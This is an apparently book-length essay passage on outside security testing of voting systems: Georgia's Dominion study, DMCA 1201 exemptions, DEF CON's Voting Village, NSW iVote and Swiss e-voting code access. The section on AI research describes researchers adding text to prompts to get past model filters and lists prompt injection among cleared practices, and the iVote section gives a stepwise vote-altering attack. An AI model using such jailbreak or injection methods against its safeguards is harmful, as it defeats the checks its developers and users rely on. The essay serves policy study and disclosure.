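Georgia began using Dominion touchscreens statewide in 2020. The touchscreen prints a paper ballot with a QR code, which voters cannot read, and a scanner counts the votes from that code. Plaintiffs in *Curling v. Raffensperger*, a long-running lawsuit over the state's voting system, wanted an expert to test whether an attacker could change the QR code. Judge Amy Totenberg allowed a test in September 2020. Halderman and Drew Springall of Auburn University spent about twelve person-weeks on it, with access to the equipment but not the source code.

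They worked out how to alter the QR codes so that the scanner would count votes the voter had not cast. Some of their attacks needed only a few minutes with a machine. In the most serious one, malicious code spread from a county's central election computer to every touchscreen in the county, so an attacker would not have to go near most of them. Halderman submitted the report on 1 July 2021, and the court sealed it.

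In 2022 Totenberg let the researchers share the report with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, through its coordinated disclosure programme. CISA published an advisory on 3 June that described nine vulnerabilities and urged officials to deal with them as soon as possible. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

Dominion then commissioned a rebuttal from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the federal government. MITRE considered six of the attacks and called them "operationally infeasible". It concluded that most could affect only one machine at a time, and it assumed that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment and software.

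The court released both reports in June 2023. Halderman objected that MITRE had tested nothing, because it had no access to the machines or their software. He also argued that the report's central assumption was already false, since people had copied Georgia's election software without authorisation. More than two dozen security experts urged MITRE to retract its report. Georgia officials dismissed the risks as theoretical, because Halderman had found them after months with the equipment in a laboratory.

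It was reasonable to ask whether anyone could carry out these attacks in a real county, but MITRE could not answer that by assuming the county's security worked. Without a machine, it also could not check how long an attack took or what traces it left. Halderman's test showed what the machine would do once an attacker reached it, but neither study measured how well Georgia's counties kept attackers out.

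Dominion wrote new software, and the Election Assistance Commission certified it in March 2023. Georgia decided not to install it until after the 2024 presidential election. In March 2025 Totenberg ruled for the state because the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning they had not shown the kind of personal harm needed to sue.

### Which terms delayed the findings?

| Review | Access | Working time | Report delivered | Report published |
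|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Sequoia code | Source code, very limited use of machines | About 6 weeks | 20 July 2007 | Early August 2007 |
| Ohio | Machines and source code | About 3 months | 7 December 2007 | 14 December 2007 |
| New Jersey | Machines and most source code | 30 days | 2 September 2008 | October 2008 with redactions, October 2010 in full |
| Georgia | Machines, no source code | About 12 person-weeks | 1 July 2021 | June 2023 with minor redactions |

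Strict rules about handling the code did not delay publication. California's reviewers worked under some of the tightest security, and their findings came out within about two weeks. It probably helped that they had already put the details a vendor could most easily object to in a confidential annex.

The long delays came when somebody could still block a report after the researchers had finished it. New Jersey's order had set a publication date, but Sequoia got publication suspended by complaining to the judge. She then limited the delay by releasing everything except the disputed passages, which stayed secret for two years and turned out not to need protection. In Georgia, nearly the whole report stayed sealed, and nobody had set a release date.

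Secrecy was easier to justify in Georgia than in New Jersey. Halderman's report described attacks on machines that millions of people would use in the next election, and Dominion had no fix ready when he submitted it. By the time the public could read the report, Dominion had a federally certified version of its software with fixes. But the seal kept the report from CISA for months, which did not make voters safer. The court could have sent it to the agency on the first day and still kept it from the public.

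The people in charge also had different interests. Bowen and Brunner had ordered their reviews and wanted the results. In New Jersey and Georgia, the state was the defendant, and a damaging report could weaken its defense.

### The vendors invite researchers in

The vendors began to change their approach in 2018, when several formed a group within IT-ISAC, an organisation through which technology companies share information about security threats. The group's main aim was to set up coordinated disclosure for voting machines. Its members published their first disclosure policies in August 2020, according to IT-ISAC's *ESRF Event Report* (2024). One came from ES&S, the company that had kept California's reviewers waiting in 2007. The policies offered a safe harbour to researchers who followed them.

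The group then organised the Election Security Research Forum, held at MITRE in September 2023. ES&S, Hart and Unisyn brought ballot scanners, touchscreens that mark paper ballots and electronic lists of voters. Dominion brought no equipment. Cohen and Woolslayer, in *Securing Our Elections Through Vulnerability Testing and Disclosure*, count 15 vetted researchers. Several had already examined election technology, some of them at the Voting Village, a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference. The researchers signed a form setting out the ground rules, but no NDA.

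An advisory board chose the researchers. Its members included Michael Specter, one of the MIT researchers who had studied the Voatz app without the company's permission. Citing conflicts of interest, the organisers did not invite anyone who had been involved in litigation related to election technology companies. That rule seems to exclude Appel and Halderman, who had led the most thorough recent studies of American machines.

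The forum lasted three days, but the researchers had only a day and a half with the equipment. They had about four and a half person-weeks in total for three vendors' systems, whereas Halderman and Springall had spent twelve on Dominion's system alone. The vendors' help partly made up for the short time. The researchers started without passwords, but some companies later gave them deeper access so that they could imitate a dishonest insider. Casey Ellis, a member of the advisory board, called the event a "successful first blind date" in Dark Reading's *Hackers Let Loose on Voting Gear Ahead of US Election Season*.

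The researchers submitted 21 reports. Cohen and Woolslayer explained that they had tried attacks such as stuffing the ballot box and disabling a scanner. IT-ISAC's account of the event does not list the flaws or give the number that vendors confirmed. It refers readers to each company's statements about its own products. In California and Ohio, by contrast, the public could read what the examiners wrote.

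The researchers were also free to publish, but some of the policies made that less certain. IT-ISAC acknowledges that vendors may ask researchers to stay silent even after 120 days if a flaw is still unpatched, since a fix may need state and federal certification before anyone can install it. Certification can be slow. In the Georgia case, nine months passed between CISA's advisory and the certification of Dominion's new software. But these requests have no final date, so delays by the vendor or the certifiers also make the public wait longer. IT-ISAC called this an open question and asked for suggestions.

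All the equipment at the forum ran software or hardware configurations that no election had yet used. Vendors could therefore fix problems before voters depended on the machines, but voters learned little about the machines already in use. The organisers hoped to hold a larger event in 2025, with more companies and with state and local election officials, but they do not appear to have published results from one.

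## What did the copyright exemption for security research change?

The researchers at the 2023 forum could examine the voting machines because the vendors had invited them. Before 2015, uninvited researchers who bought a used machine and bypassed its software protection risked a copyright suit, even if they never copied or sold the software. An exemption largely removed that risk, but researchers still had to find a machine. AI researchers later asked for a similar exemption, and the US Copyright Office refused because it didn't think copyright law was stopping them.

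### The ban on bypassing digital locks

Section 1201 of the DMCA, which Congress passed in 1998, makes it illegal to bypass a technological measure, such as a password or encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work. Bypassing covers decrypting the work, or disabling or otherwise avoiding the measure, without the copyright owner's authority.

The ban applied to voting machines because copyright protects software as well as films and music. A county may own the machine, but the vendor normally keeps the copyright in the program. A researcher who decrypts that program to look for flaws can violate Section 1201 without infringing the copyright, because bypassing the encryption is a separate violation. A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 in damages for each bypass.

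Congress included some permanent exceptions. The one for security testing requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, and whether researchers qualify depends partly on whether they share their findings with the developer. Researchers said the exceptions left them unsure whether the law protected their work. The U.S. Copyright Office agreed in *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2015) that the exceptions were inadequate.

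### How researchers get an exemption

Congress also created a process for granting temporary exemptions. Every three years the Copyright Office invites petitions and sorts them into classes. Supporters submit evidence, opponents answer, supporters reply, and the Office usually holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Any exemption lasts three years.

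Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will probably hinder lawful uses of a particular class of works during the next three years. This takes a lot of work. The 2015 round drew 44 petitions and nearly 40,000 comments, and the Copyright Office heard 63 witnesses over seven days. The resulting exemptions were still temporary, and all would have expired in 2018 if nobody had asked for them again.

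Renewing the exemption used to require making the whole case again. Now, if nobody raises a serious objection, the Register can recommend renewal based on the earlier evidence. Anyone who wants to change the wording still has to file a new petition (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024).

### Voting machines went first

In 2014 two groups of academics asked for an exemption covering security research on all software. Carmakers, medical-device companies and software trade groups objected. Three federal agencies also had reservations, and the Department of Transportation worried that researchers might not understand how their work could affect road safety.

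In October 2015 the Register recommended a narrower exemption for consumer devices, vehicles and some medical devices. The rule expressly included voting machines among the consumer devices. It delayed most of the exemption for twelve months to give other agencies time to respond. The delay applied "except as to voting machines", because nobody had offered a reason to delay those, so researchers could rely on the exemption for voting machines from 28 October 2015. Accounts that date the change to October 2016 give the start date for the other devices.

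The exemption applied only to machines that researchers had acquired lawfully, so one from an anonymous source, like the machine Hari Prasad studied in India, might not have qualified. Researchers could bypass the lock "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research", and only in a controlled environment and without breaking any other law. They also had to use what they learned mainly to make such machines, or the people who use them, safer.

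Manufacturers also wanted the exemption to require researchers to report flaws to them and allow time for repairs before publishing. The Register supported responsible disclosure but found opinion too divided to write a rule, so researchers and manufacturers were left to argue about publication dates themselves.

### The Voting Village

In July 2017 the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas opened a room called the Voting Village, where attendees could try to break into more than 25 pieces of election equipment. The organisers included Matt Blaze, who had led California's review of the Sequoia code, and the Finnish security researcher Harri Hursti. They bought used machines on eBay and at government surplus sales. Without the exemption, participants would have risked copyright suits.

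The Danish computer scientist Carsten Schürmann took control of a WinVote voting machine over Wi-Fi within minutes, using a flaw that experts had known about since 2003. By the end of the weekend, the organisers reported, participants had broken into every piece of equipment in some way. They also found the personal records of more than 650,000 Tennessee voters on an electronic poll book, a device for checking in voters, because nobody had wiped it before selling it.

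Virginia had stopped using the WinVote in 2015 but still had other paperless touchscreens. After the conference, its election department asked the state's IT agency to test them, and in September 2017 the state withdrew approval from all of them.

The vendors were more critical. Before the 2018 event, ES&S told its customers that participants would certainly get inside some machines, because they would have unlimited access without the poll workers, locks and seals of a real election. The National Association of Secretaries of State made a similar complaint. ES&S also warned US senators that open hacking events could help foreign spies. Hursti said vendors had sent threatening letters telling eBay sellers that it was illegal to sell the machines.

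The complaint about unrealistic conditions was as fair as it had been when Diebold made it in 2003, and some of the equipment was obsolete. The least useful exhibit was probably the 2018 one in which children attacked imitation state election websites. News reports said that an 11-year-old had hacked a copy of Florida's results page in ten minutes, but adults had built the site with a known weakness for the children to find. Even on a real results page, the attack would have changed the published figures, not the votes.

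A finding about ES&S's Model 650, a high-speed ballot scanner, was much more valuable. The organisers reported in 2018 that it still had a serious flaw that Ohio's official reviewers, who had full access to the source code, had described in 2007. ES&S answered that it had stopped making the scanner in 2008 and that the flaw would be extremely hard to exploit in a real election. That may be true, but many counties were still counting ballots with it.

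The Village also showed how little preparation some attacks took. California's and Ohio's experts had worked for weeks with the vendors' source code, while many of the people at DEF CON broke into machines within a weekend, with no source code and without ever having seen a voting machine before. They found fewer new flaws than the state reviewers had, but they made it harder to argue that only a specialist with privileged access could exploit the flaws already known.

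### The vendors go to the Copyright Office

The 2015 rule lists no voting-machine vendor among the opponents of the security-research petitions. In the next round, Dominion, ES&S and Hart InterCivic sent a lawyer, Steve Englund, to argue against a wider exemption. The first Voting Village took place between the two rounds, which may be why the vendors became interested.

Researchers wanted the Office to extend the exemption beyond consumer devices. Halderman told the 2018 hearing that much security research concerns the systems behind businesses, industry and communications networks. Englund answered that election equipment was already tested enough and that there were "abundant opportunities for independent testing", according to CyberScoop's *Security researchers and industry reps clash over voting machine security testing*. He said states and counties could negotiate for tests in their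 contracts, and he knew of no case in which a vendor's copyright terms had prevented an independent test that a state or county wanted.

Halderman replied that there had certainly been local governments that asked and were refused, or that never asked because they expected a refusal. Union County, New Jersey, which dropped its 2008 test after Sequoia's threat, is very close to the case Englund said he had not heard of. Dominion, one of Englund's clients, had bought Sequoia's business in 2010.

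Blake Reid, a technology policy professor at the University of Colorado, pointed out that asking permission could provoke a threat to sue. Christian Troncoso, a software industry representative, objected that not every self-described security researcher would be as careful as the ones at the hearing. That is true, but the exemption protected only good-faith research, and copyright law was unlikely to deter someone planning to rig an election.

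Englund also said at the hearing that vendors would secure their machines without outside pressure, because his three clients competed with one another. Kit Walsh, a lawyer at EFF, replied that the vendors competed on how secure customers thought the machines were, so they had a reason to keep truthful reports of flaws quiet. Walsh had the better argument, at least for customers whose contracts stopped them from commissioning a test.

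In October 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of device types. Researchers could now study software on any device they had lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator had agreed. For copyright purposes, a county could therefore authorise research on its own vote-counting system without the vendor's consent.

Until the 2021 round, researchers who broke any other law during their work also lost the copyright exemption, so a single mistake could expose them to two sets of claims. The 2021 round ended this automatic loss, though under the new text the exemption is "not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability" under other laws.

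In 2024 nobody opposed renewal, not even the vendors who had sent Englund six years earlier. The petitioners cited professors' research on voting machines as one reason to keep the exemption. By then several vendors had their own disclosure policies, and the exemption had been in force for nine years.

### What researchers still lacked

The exemption applies only to the copyright ban. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, companies can still sue researchers who enter somebody else's computer without authorisation. Contracts also remain in force, so a county that has promised its vendor not to lend out a machine is still bound by that promise.

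Section 1201 also bans supplying products and services designed for bypassing locks, and the Librarian cannot make exceptions to that ban. A researcher may write and use a program to unlock a voting machine, but might take a legal risk by giving it to a colleague who wants to repeat the test.

The exemption removed one legal barrier, but it does not require anyone to supply a machine. Vendors can refuse to sell to researchers, and counties seldom get rid of equipment they are still using. Researchers who rely on eBay therefore tend to study old models, and vendors can dismiss the findings as out of date, as Diebold did. Researchers still needed a vendor, a customer or a court to give them access to current machines.

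### AI researchers ask for the same protection

The problem is worse for frontier models that run only on their developers' servers. Researchers can't buy a used one, so they need an account, which the developer can close.

In the round that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study racial, gender and other biases in generative AI. Weiss took little further part, but others widened the request to cover "trustworthiness" research, including work on discrimination, sexual images and other harmful outputs. These supporters included a group of academic researchers; the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection for security research; and HackerOne, which had dropped Voatz as a client in 2020. They argued that the existing exemption might not protect trustworthiness research because a biased answer is not necessarily a security flaw.

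The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes the obstacles researchers reported. Developers required accounts and could revoke them, limited how many prompts a user could send, and used filters to block some prompts. Researchers wanted to get around these controls, for example by adding text to a prompt so that the filter would let it through. Academics said that the fear of losing an account could be enough to stop a project, because researchers needed the same accounts for other work. The legal risk under Section 1201 made this worse. The Hacking Policy Council (2024) also argued that the large number of signatures on a letter calling for legal protection showed a likely chilling effect.

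The researchers had some support in government. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of AI safety research. NTIA recommended an exemption. It thought Section 1201 did not apply to most of the activities the researchers described, but that certain prompts might violate it. NTIA also accepted the academics' evidence that the law was discouraging research.

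The named opponents were a trade group for app developers, two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of creative industries. No frontier developer was among them under its own name. The disc-protection bodies said manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, and worried that a broad exemption might therefore let people break the locks on films. They and the creative industries coalition also said the researchers had not identified a lock they needed to bypass.

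Englund also returned, this time speaking for the creative industries. He said that if researchers were abandoning projects for fear of breaking a service's terms, an exemption would not help, because the Office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations".

### Why the Office said no

The Register agreed with much of the researchers' case, calling the research important and finding that it probably did not infringe copyright. But she recommended denying the exemption because the difficulties came from the companies' control of their own online services, which an exemption would not change, and because the researchers' methods probably did not violate Section 1201 anyway. The Librarian accepted her recommendation.

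The second reason depends on what counts as a lock. A password on a voting machine keeps people away from the program inside, while a limit on prompts only controls how often people can use a service they have already reached. Researchers who trick a model into answering a forbidden question change its output but do not gain access to its code or weights.

Some of the petition's supporters welcomed this reasoning. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* interpreted the decision as clearing four practices under Section 1201: opening a new account after a ban, getting around rate limits, writing prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* called the rationale "actually good news".

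The Office's interpretation was good news, but it does not bind a court, and NTIA had already disagreed with part of it. Companies also continue to test how far Section 1201 reaches online. Google sued a company under that section for automatically collecting Google's search results. A judge dismissed the case in July 2026 but left Google free to file again, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*. Sending a model thousands of automated prompts is different from collecting search results, but researchers who do it would have reason to watch such cases.

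The Register was probably right about the main obstacle, because a developer could still have closed a researcher's account even if she had granted the exemption. Only a promise from the developer, or a law that limits what it may do, would address that. She and the Librarian suggested that Congress and other agencies take up the issue.

### The 2027 round

The exemption for good-faith security research is up for renewal again. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), the Register of Copyrights intends to recommend renewing it and every other existing exemption except the one for medical-device repair, which drew serious opposition. If the Librarian of Congress agrees, the security exemption will last until October 2030.

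AI research has no exemption to renew, so supporters of one would need to file a new petition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sorts the new requests, along with the disputed medical-device exemption, into ten classes. It names only one of those classes, for repair, so it is unclear whether anyone has asked again for an AI exemption. Supporters of new exemptions must submit their evidence by 7 December 2026, and opponents must respond by 22 February 2027. In 2024 the Register invited AI researchers to return if they could show that Section 1201 itself was hindering them, but evidence of closed accounts alone would probably fail again.

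## What did iVote show about testing an election system from outside?

Researchers cannot buy a used internet voting system or a used frontier model on eBay. The programs that receive and count the votes run on servers the election authority controls, and outsiders see only what those servers send to a voter's browser. In March 2015, two computer scientists examined iVote, the internet voting system of the Australian state of New South Wales, while people were voting with it.

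### What outsiders could see

iVote began in 2011 as a way for people with impaired vision to vote in secret. The state later opened it to people with other disabilities, people living more than 20 km from a polling place, and anyone who declared that they would be out of the state on election day. NSW Electoral Commission's *Report on the Conduct of the 2015 State General Election* (2015) counted 283,699 iVote users among about 4.6 million voters. The Spanish company Scytl had developed the 2015 version with the commission, which runs the state's elections.

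A voter registered, received an eight-digit ID and chose a six-digit PIN. After voting on the website, she got a 12-digit receipt number. She could then phone an automated service, enter all three numbers and hear her vote read back. She could also look up her receipt number online to see whether the final count included a vote with that number.

The researchers were Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne and Alex Halderman, who had already studied the Diebold and Indian machines. Neither could vote in New South Wales, so they went no further than the login page of the real site. They read hundreds of pages of design documents and the code that the site sent to browsers. The commission also ran a practice site where anyone could cast a mock ballot. The practice site used substantially the same browser code, so the researchers could attack their own mock votes there.

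Teague and Halderman had a little more than black-box access, because anyone can read the code a website sends to a browser. But the commission had not published the code for the servers that received, checked and counted the votes. Breaking into the live system was also punishable by three years in jail, according to Princeton CITP's *Security flaw in New South Wales puts thousands of online votes*, the post announcing their findings.

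### How an attacker could change a vote

The commission's main voting server passed a standard test of its encryption. But the voting page also loaded a script from an outside server running Piwik, an analytics tool that helped the commission see where users were having trouble. That server got an F on the same test. The script ran inside the voting page, so anyone who could replace it could control what the page did.

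In *The New South Wales iVote System*, Halderman and Teague (2015) traced the problem to weak encryption that US export rules had encouraged in the 1990s and that the analytics server still supported. The FREAK attack, which became public on 3 March, less than two weeks before voting opened, could exploit this weakness.

1. The attacker connects to the analytics server, gets one of its weak keys and works out the secret half. This took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing power. The server normally changed the key every hour, but the researchers could make it keep the same one for 17 to 21 hours by holding a connection open.
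2. The attacker gets between a voter and the analytics server, for example by infecting a Wi-Fi router.
3. When the voter's browser contacts the server, the attacker changes the request to ask for weak encryption. Several popular browsers had a bug that made them accept the weak key.
4. The attacker poses as the analytics server and sends a malicious script to the browser.
5. The script changes the vote just before the voting page encrypts it. It also sends the attacker the voter's real choices, PIN and receipt number.

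The screen still showed the voter's choices, and the commission received what looked like a valid vote from an eligible voter. An attacker who worked out one key could use it against any number of people for at least ten hours.

Browser makers had released fixes for most browsers by about 10 March, but many voters had probably not installed them. Even with those fixes, every popular browser was vulnerable to a second attack, Logjam, which the analytics server's settings also allowed. Halderman was on the team that found it. The two researchers kept Logjam secret until 20 May, almost two months after the election, because browser makers were still working on fixes.

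### Could the telephone check have caught it?

The commission relied on the telephone service to reveal an attack like this. But voters learned how to use the service from the voting website, so a malicious script could give them the number of a fake service that read back the choices they had intended.

An attacker could also hold back the vote for a few seconds before showing the receipt number. A voter who closed the page before the number appeared could never check her vote, so the attacker could safely submit a false one. If she waited, the attacker could submit her real vote and try someone else. The phone service for checking votes closed when the polls did, so people who voted at the last minute had no time to call.

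Halderman and Teague described a more elaborate attack, which they could not test without interfering with real votes. The attacker sends a voter to a fake registration page and gives her the ID and PIN of someone with similar views who has already voted. If she makes the same choices as that person, both of them hear the right vote when they call to check. The attacker then uses her real registration to vote for a different candidate. Many voters make identical choices because Australian parties hand out cards suggesting how to rank the candidates. In the neighbouring state of Victoria, about 40% of voters followed their party's card exactly.

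Even a voter who heard the wrong choices could not prove it. Some voters would always complain by mistake, and iVote gave officials no evidence to tell those mistakes from an attack.

The check still offered some protection against an attacker who used none of these tricks. The commission said that 1.7% of iVote users had called the service. At that rate, changing 3,177 votes at random would on average have affected about 54 people who checked, and officials would probably have noticed 54 similar complaints. But somebody able to rewrite the voting page could easily use one of the tricks too.

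### Repair, publication and the commission's reply

Halderman and Teague reported the flaw to CERT Australia, the national computer emergency team, at about 2 p.m. on Friday 20 March. CERT told the commission, which switched off the analytics script around midday on Saturday. This also happened to stop the Logjam attack. The repair took less than a day, but voting had been open since Monday and about 66,000 people had already voted.

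The researchers published on Sunday, after they saw that the commission had fixed the problem, with six days of voting left. They advised people to vote on paper. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes, less than 5% of the votes cast while the system was vulnerable. Nobody has shown that an attacker used the flaw.

The commission's chief information officer, Ian Brightwell, said the claims were overstated, as Barwick reported in *NSW Electoral Commission defends iVote system*. He argued that the attack required great expertise and several preconditions, and was about as likely as "a malicious postman replacing a postal vote". He also said the verification service would reveal any large-scale attack.

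Brightwell was right that an attacker had to intercept each voter's connection, so changing thousands of votes meant intercepting thousands of people. But an attacker who did not care which votes to change could look for badly protected networks anywhere in the state. The attack could also run automatically and from a distance, whereas a dishonest postman can reach only the envelopes on his round. Two people had worked it out in less than a week, although both were among the world's leading experts.

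Brightwell's reassurance rested partly on advice from the security firm CSC. Easton (2015), in *Manageable risk*, reported that CSC's regional head of cyber security had helped manage iVote's security controls, so the firm's advice was not fully independent. At the same conference that August, Brightwell admitted that using the analytics server had been his own "compromise decision" and "probably wasn't a great decision". He said the commission had looked at its logs and did not believe anyone had exploited the flaw. But server logs could not show whether anyone had, because the attack changed votes in the browser before they reached the server.

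The commission had also said that none of the voters who used the telephone check found anything wrong. Teague disputed this at a parliamentary inquiry in 2016, according to Computerworld's *NSW’s eVoting system under fire*. The commission's own consultants, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), had logged an incident in which a faulty file "was preventing verification". Teague thought the commission had left out callers who could not retrieve any vote. More than a year after the election, it had not published how many such callers there were.

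As another test, Brightwell suggested comparing the online results with the paper ones. Teague, Culnane and colleagues (2017) later told the commission that the upper-house results had differed noticeably. That is not strong evidence of fraud, because the people who voted online may have had different views from those who used paper. Officials had also accidentally left two small parties off part of the online ballot, which could have affected the results, and 19,000 people voted before anyone corrected the error.

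Brightwell also complained that the researchers had gone to the media without showing the commission their report, and that they had not disclosed their positions on the advisory board of Verified Voting, which he called an anti-internet-voting lobby group. They should probably have mentioned the connection, but it had no bearing on whether the attack worked. The commission had also learned of the flaw through CERT and fixed it before the public heard about it.

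### A second flaw, and a five-year promise of silence

After the 2015 election, a parliamentary committee asked for an independent review of iVote before the next one. Roger Wilkins, a former head of the federal Attorney-General's Department, carried it out and found the security adequate for the 2019 election. He also questioned keeping the source code secret, according to iTnews' *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system*.

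In January 2019, two months before the election, the commission invited researchers to apply to examine the code. According to CIO's *NSW Electoral Commission invites scrutiny of iVote source code* (2019), Teague said participants had to agree not to disclose their findings for up to five years. A reviewer who found a serious flaw might therefore have had to keep it secret through that election and the next one in 2023. Teague objected that outsiders should be able to assess the code before an election, so that someone could fix any flaws they found.

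Researchers saw related code anyway, because Switzerland had opened up the code of a voting system that, like iVote, used Scytl's software. In March 2019 Teague, Sarah Jamie Lewis and Olivier Pereira reported two flaws in the mathematical proofs that the Swiss system used to show nobody had altered the votes. In New South Wales's election that same month, 234,404 people voted through iVote.

The commission confirmed that iVote contained the first flaw, but said an attacker would need physical access to a machine not connected to any other computer. It called the second flaw "not relevant" to iVote. In November Teague showed that this was wrong, because a slightly modified attack could turn valid iVote votes into invalid ones while still producing a proof that everything was in order. iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election* reported the commission's answer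 that an expert would have had to gain access to the machine and bypass several other controls.

That made an attack by a stranger much less likely than in 2015. But the proof was supposed to show that the count was right even if an insider had tampered with it, so trusting the commission's controls over its own staff defeated much of the proof's purpose. Scytl did not supply an improved proof until October 2019, seven months after the election.

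By then the commission was offering better terms. Since July, approved reviewers had been offered a year's access to the code. They had to report any flaws to Scytl and could publish after 45 days. Scytl said more than 60 people had joined by November, and Teague was one of them. Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW’s iVote platform confirmed by researcher* (2019) reported that she gave Scytl and the commission the required 45 days, although she had found the flaw in Scytl's description of the system and had not yet looked at the code. Scytl thanked her publicly. The 45-day wait seems to have worked well, but the programme opened four months after the election it might have helped.

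State law made sharing the code risky even after the wait became shorter. In April 2021, iTnews' *NSW govt agrees to open iVote code to public* reported that anyone who disclosed it without the commission's authorisation faced a fine of $22,000, two years in prison, or both. The government had just promised to release the code at least six months before the next election and to limit non-disclosure agreements. But it rejected an expert panel that could publicly recommend against using iVote, saying this would undermine the electoral commissioner's independence. Teague called the changes a "face-saving rearrangement of deckchairs" and noted that they didn't guarantee the public would hear about a serious flaw.

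### The 2021 failure

iVote did not last until the next state election. In December 2021 a fault in the registration system prevented some people from voting in the local council elections. The Supreme Court voided three of the contests, and voters had to go back to the polls, according to InnovationAus. There had been a warning in 2019, when iVote registration also went down on the eve of the state election.

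The commission suspended iVote in January 2022 and decided in March not to use it at the 2023 election. It denied that the council elections were the reason. Scytl had told the commission that the software needed an upgrade, and the commissioner, John Schmidt, said there was "insufficient time for adequate customisation and performance testing" (quoted in InnovationAus' *No return to digital voting in NSW before 2027*).

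Schmidt's later review concluded that internet voting might return on a small scale from 2027, for up to 4,000 blind or low-vision voters. InnovationAus' *Budget crunch sinks NSW digital voting revival* reported that the government then turned down the commission's requests for money. NSW Parliament's *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Elections) Bill 2026* (2026), passed in March 2026, bars internet voting at the 2027 state election and at by-elections before the 2031 election. Blind and low-vision voters, for whom the state first built iVote, may vote by telephone, and a breakdown of the phone service will not by itself invalidate a result.

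### What the outsiders could not reach

The 2015 study caught a flaw that the commission's own security testing had missed. Halderman and Teague said nobody had told officials before the election because the code and detailed design were secret, but that was only part of the reason. Brightwell said he had not wanted the analytics server in the original design, and that it was added as a compromise when the commission rolled the system out. An expert who read the server code a few months earlier might never have seen the analytics server, and FREAK was not yet public. The researchers found the problem because they were examining the website people were using that week.

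But outsiders could not follow a vote once it left the browser. PwC's report revealed that the commission had unlocked the system the day before the 2015 election so that Scytl could improve the vote database's performance. By then the database held almost two weeks of votes. Teague asked the inquiry who had tested the update. Outsiders could not have answered that from the website, and before the report came out they could not have known about the update.

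Reviewers would also have needed to see the final version of the code. The commission hired a company called Demtech to examine iVote's code for the 2019 election, but gave it an unfinished copy. Demtech found that the part that shuffles the votes was still under development and had apparently not gone through quality checks. It also raised a concern about the proof of correct decryption, where Teague later demonstrated her attack. The commission decided that none of Demtech's findings was serious enough to stop it from using the software.

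Officials in Washington, DC, gave outsiders far more freedom in 2010, when they invited people to attack the city's new online voting system. Teague and Halderman recalled that Halderman's team took over the election server within 48 hours, changed every vote and added film characters as candidates. Officials took nearly two business days to notice, and noticed only because the team had made the website play the University of Michigan's fight song. In New South Wales, the researchers could have gone to prison for trying the same thing on the live server.

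By 2023 even Scytl was recommending more openness. It suggested in a submission to Schmidt's review that New South Wales study Switzerland, which had published its e-voting system's source code and invited the public to attack the system, according to iTnews' *Scytl asks NSW to 'study' Swiss e-voting intrusion test*.

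## What did Switzerland learn when it published its voting code?

In February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, published the source code of a new internet voting system. Swiss law required this before the system could serve all voters. Less than five weeks later, researchers announced that an insider could change votes and still produce a proof that nobody had touched them. More flaws followed, and nobody in Switzerland could vote online between mid-2019 and June 2023. During that time, the government replaced the access terms that researchers had objected to.

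### Why the law required publication

Switzerland's 26 cantons, or regions, run its ballots. Since 2004, 15 of them have let some people vote online, in more than 300 trials, according to the Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*. To offer online voting, a canton needs a licence from the Federal Council, the national government, and then permission from the Federal Chancellery for each ballot.

Until 2022, the safeguards a canton needed depended on what share of its voters could vote online. Since 2016, four cantons had used a Swiss Post system certified for up to half of the electorate. It let each voter check that it had recorded her choices. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a successor for up to 100% of voters, sVote 2.1, supplied by Scytl, the company behind iVote. The new system also had to let auditors check that nobody had altered the recorded votes before the count. The Swiss call these two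 checks together "complete verifiability".

Auditors make the second check by running a program over a set of mathematical proofs. If the proofs are badly designed, the program will approve a false result, and neither voters nor auditors will notice, so it is very important that competent people read the design. The ordinance in force at the time required the code to be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet". It let anyone examine, change and run the code for non-commercial purposes and publish studies of it. The Federal Chancellery's *Partial revision of the Ordinance on Political Rights*, which explains the later rules, adds that disclosure makes the public less reliant on particular people and organisations.

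### The 2019 access agreement

Swiss Post met this duty with a registration page and a contract, the *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*. The agreement repeated the right to study the code and publish, but attached conditions.

Researchers had to register, and Swiss Post logged their access. Only individuals acting on their own responsibility could sign the agreement, which excluded companies, institutions, governments and anyone acting as their employee. Each member of a team had to register separately. Researchers therefore signed without the backing of a university or legal charity, which many of their American counterparts had.

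People who registered for access could not share the code or their login, or forward emails they received about a report. A cryptographer who wanted a colleague's opinion on a suspicious passage of code had to get the colleague to register first.

Anyone who found a flaw had to report it on GitLab, a website for sharing code, and mark the report "confidential" so that only the project team could read it. Swiss Post and Scytl would then decide "at their sole discretion" whether the flaw needed correcting.

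Researchers also had to consult Swiss Post before publishing any findings. They could publish a flaw only after the owners had acknowledged the report and 45 days had passed since the last communication about it. The owners could set a longer period, and they could also restart the 45 days by sending another email. An AI evaluator's contract could just as easily allow such restarts. Even without an extension or a restart, a flaw reported on the day the code came out would have stayed secret until 24 March, the last day of a public hacking test that Swiss Post was about to run.

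Another clause banned any action "intended to negatively affect the reputation" of the owners or of an election authority. Announcing that a voting system allows undetectable fraud is likely to hurt someone's reputation. A researcher might have been able to show that she didn't intend that harm, but she would have had to do so in a court in Berne.

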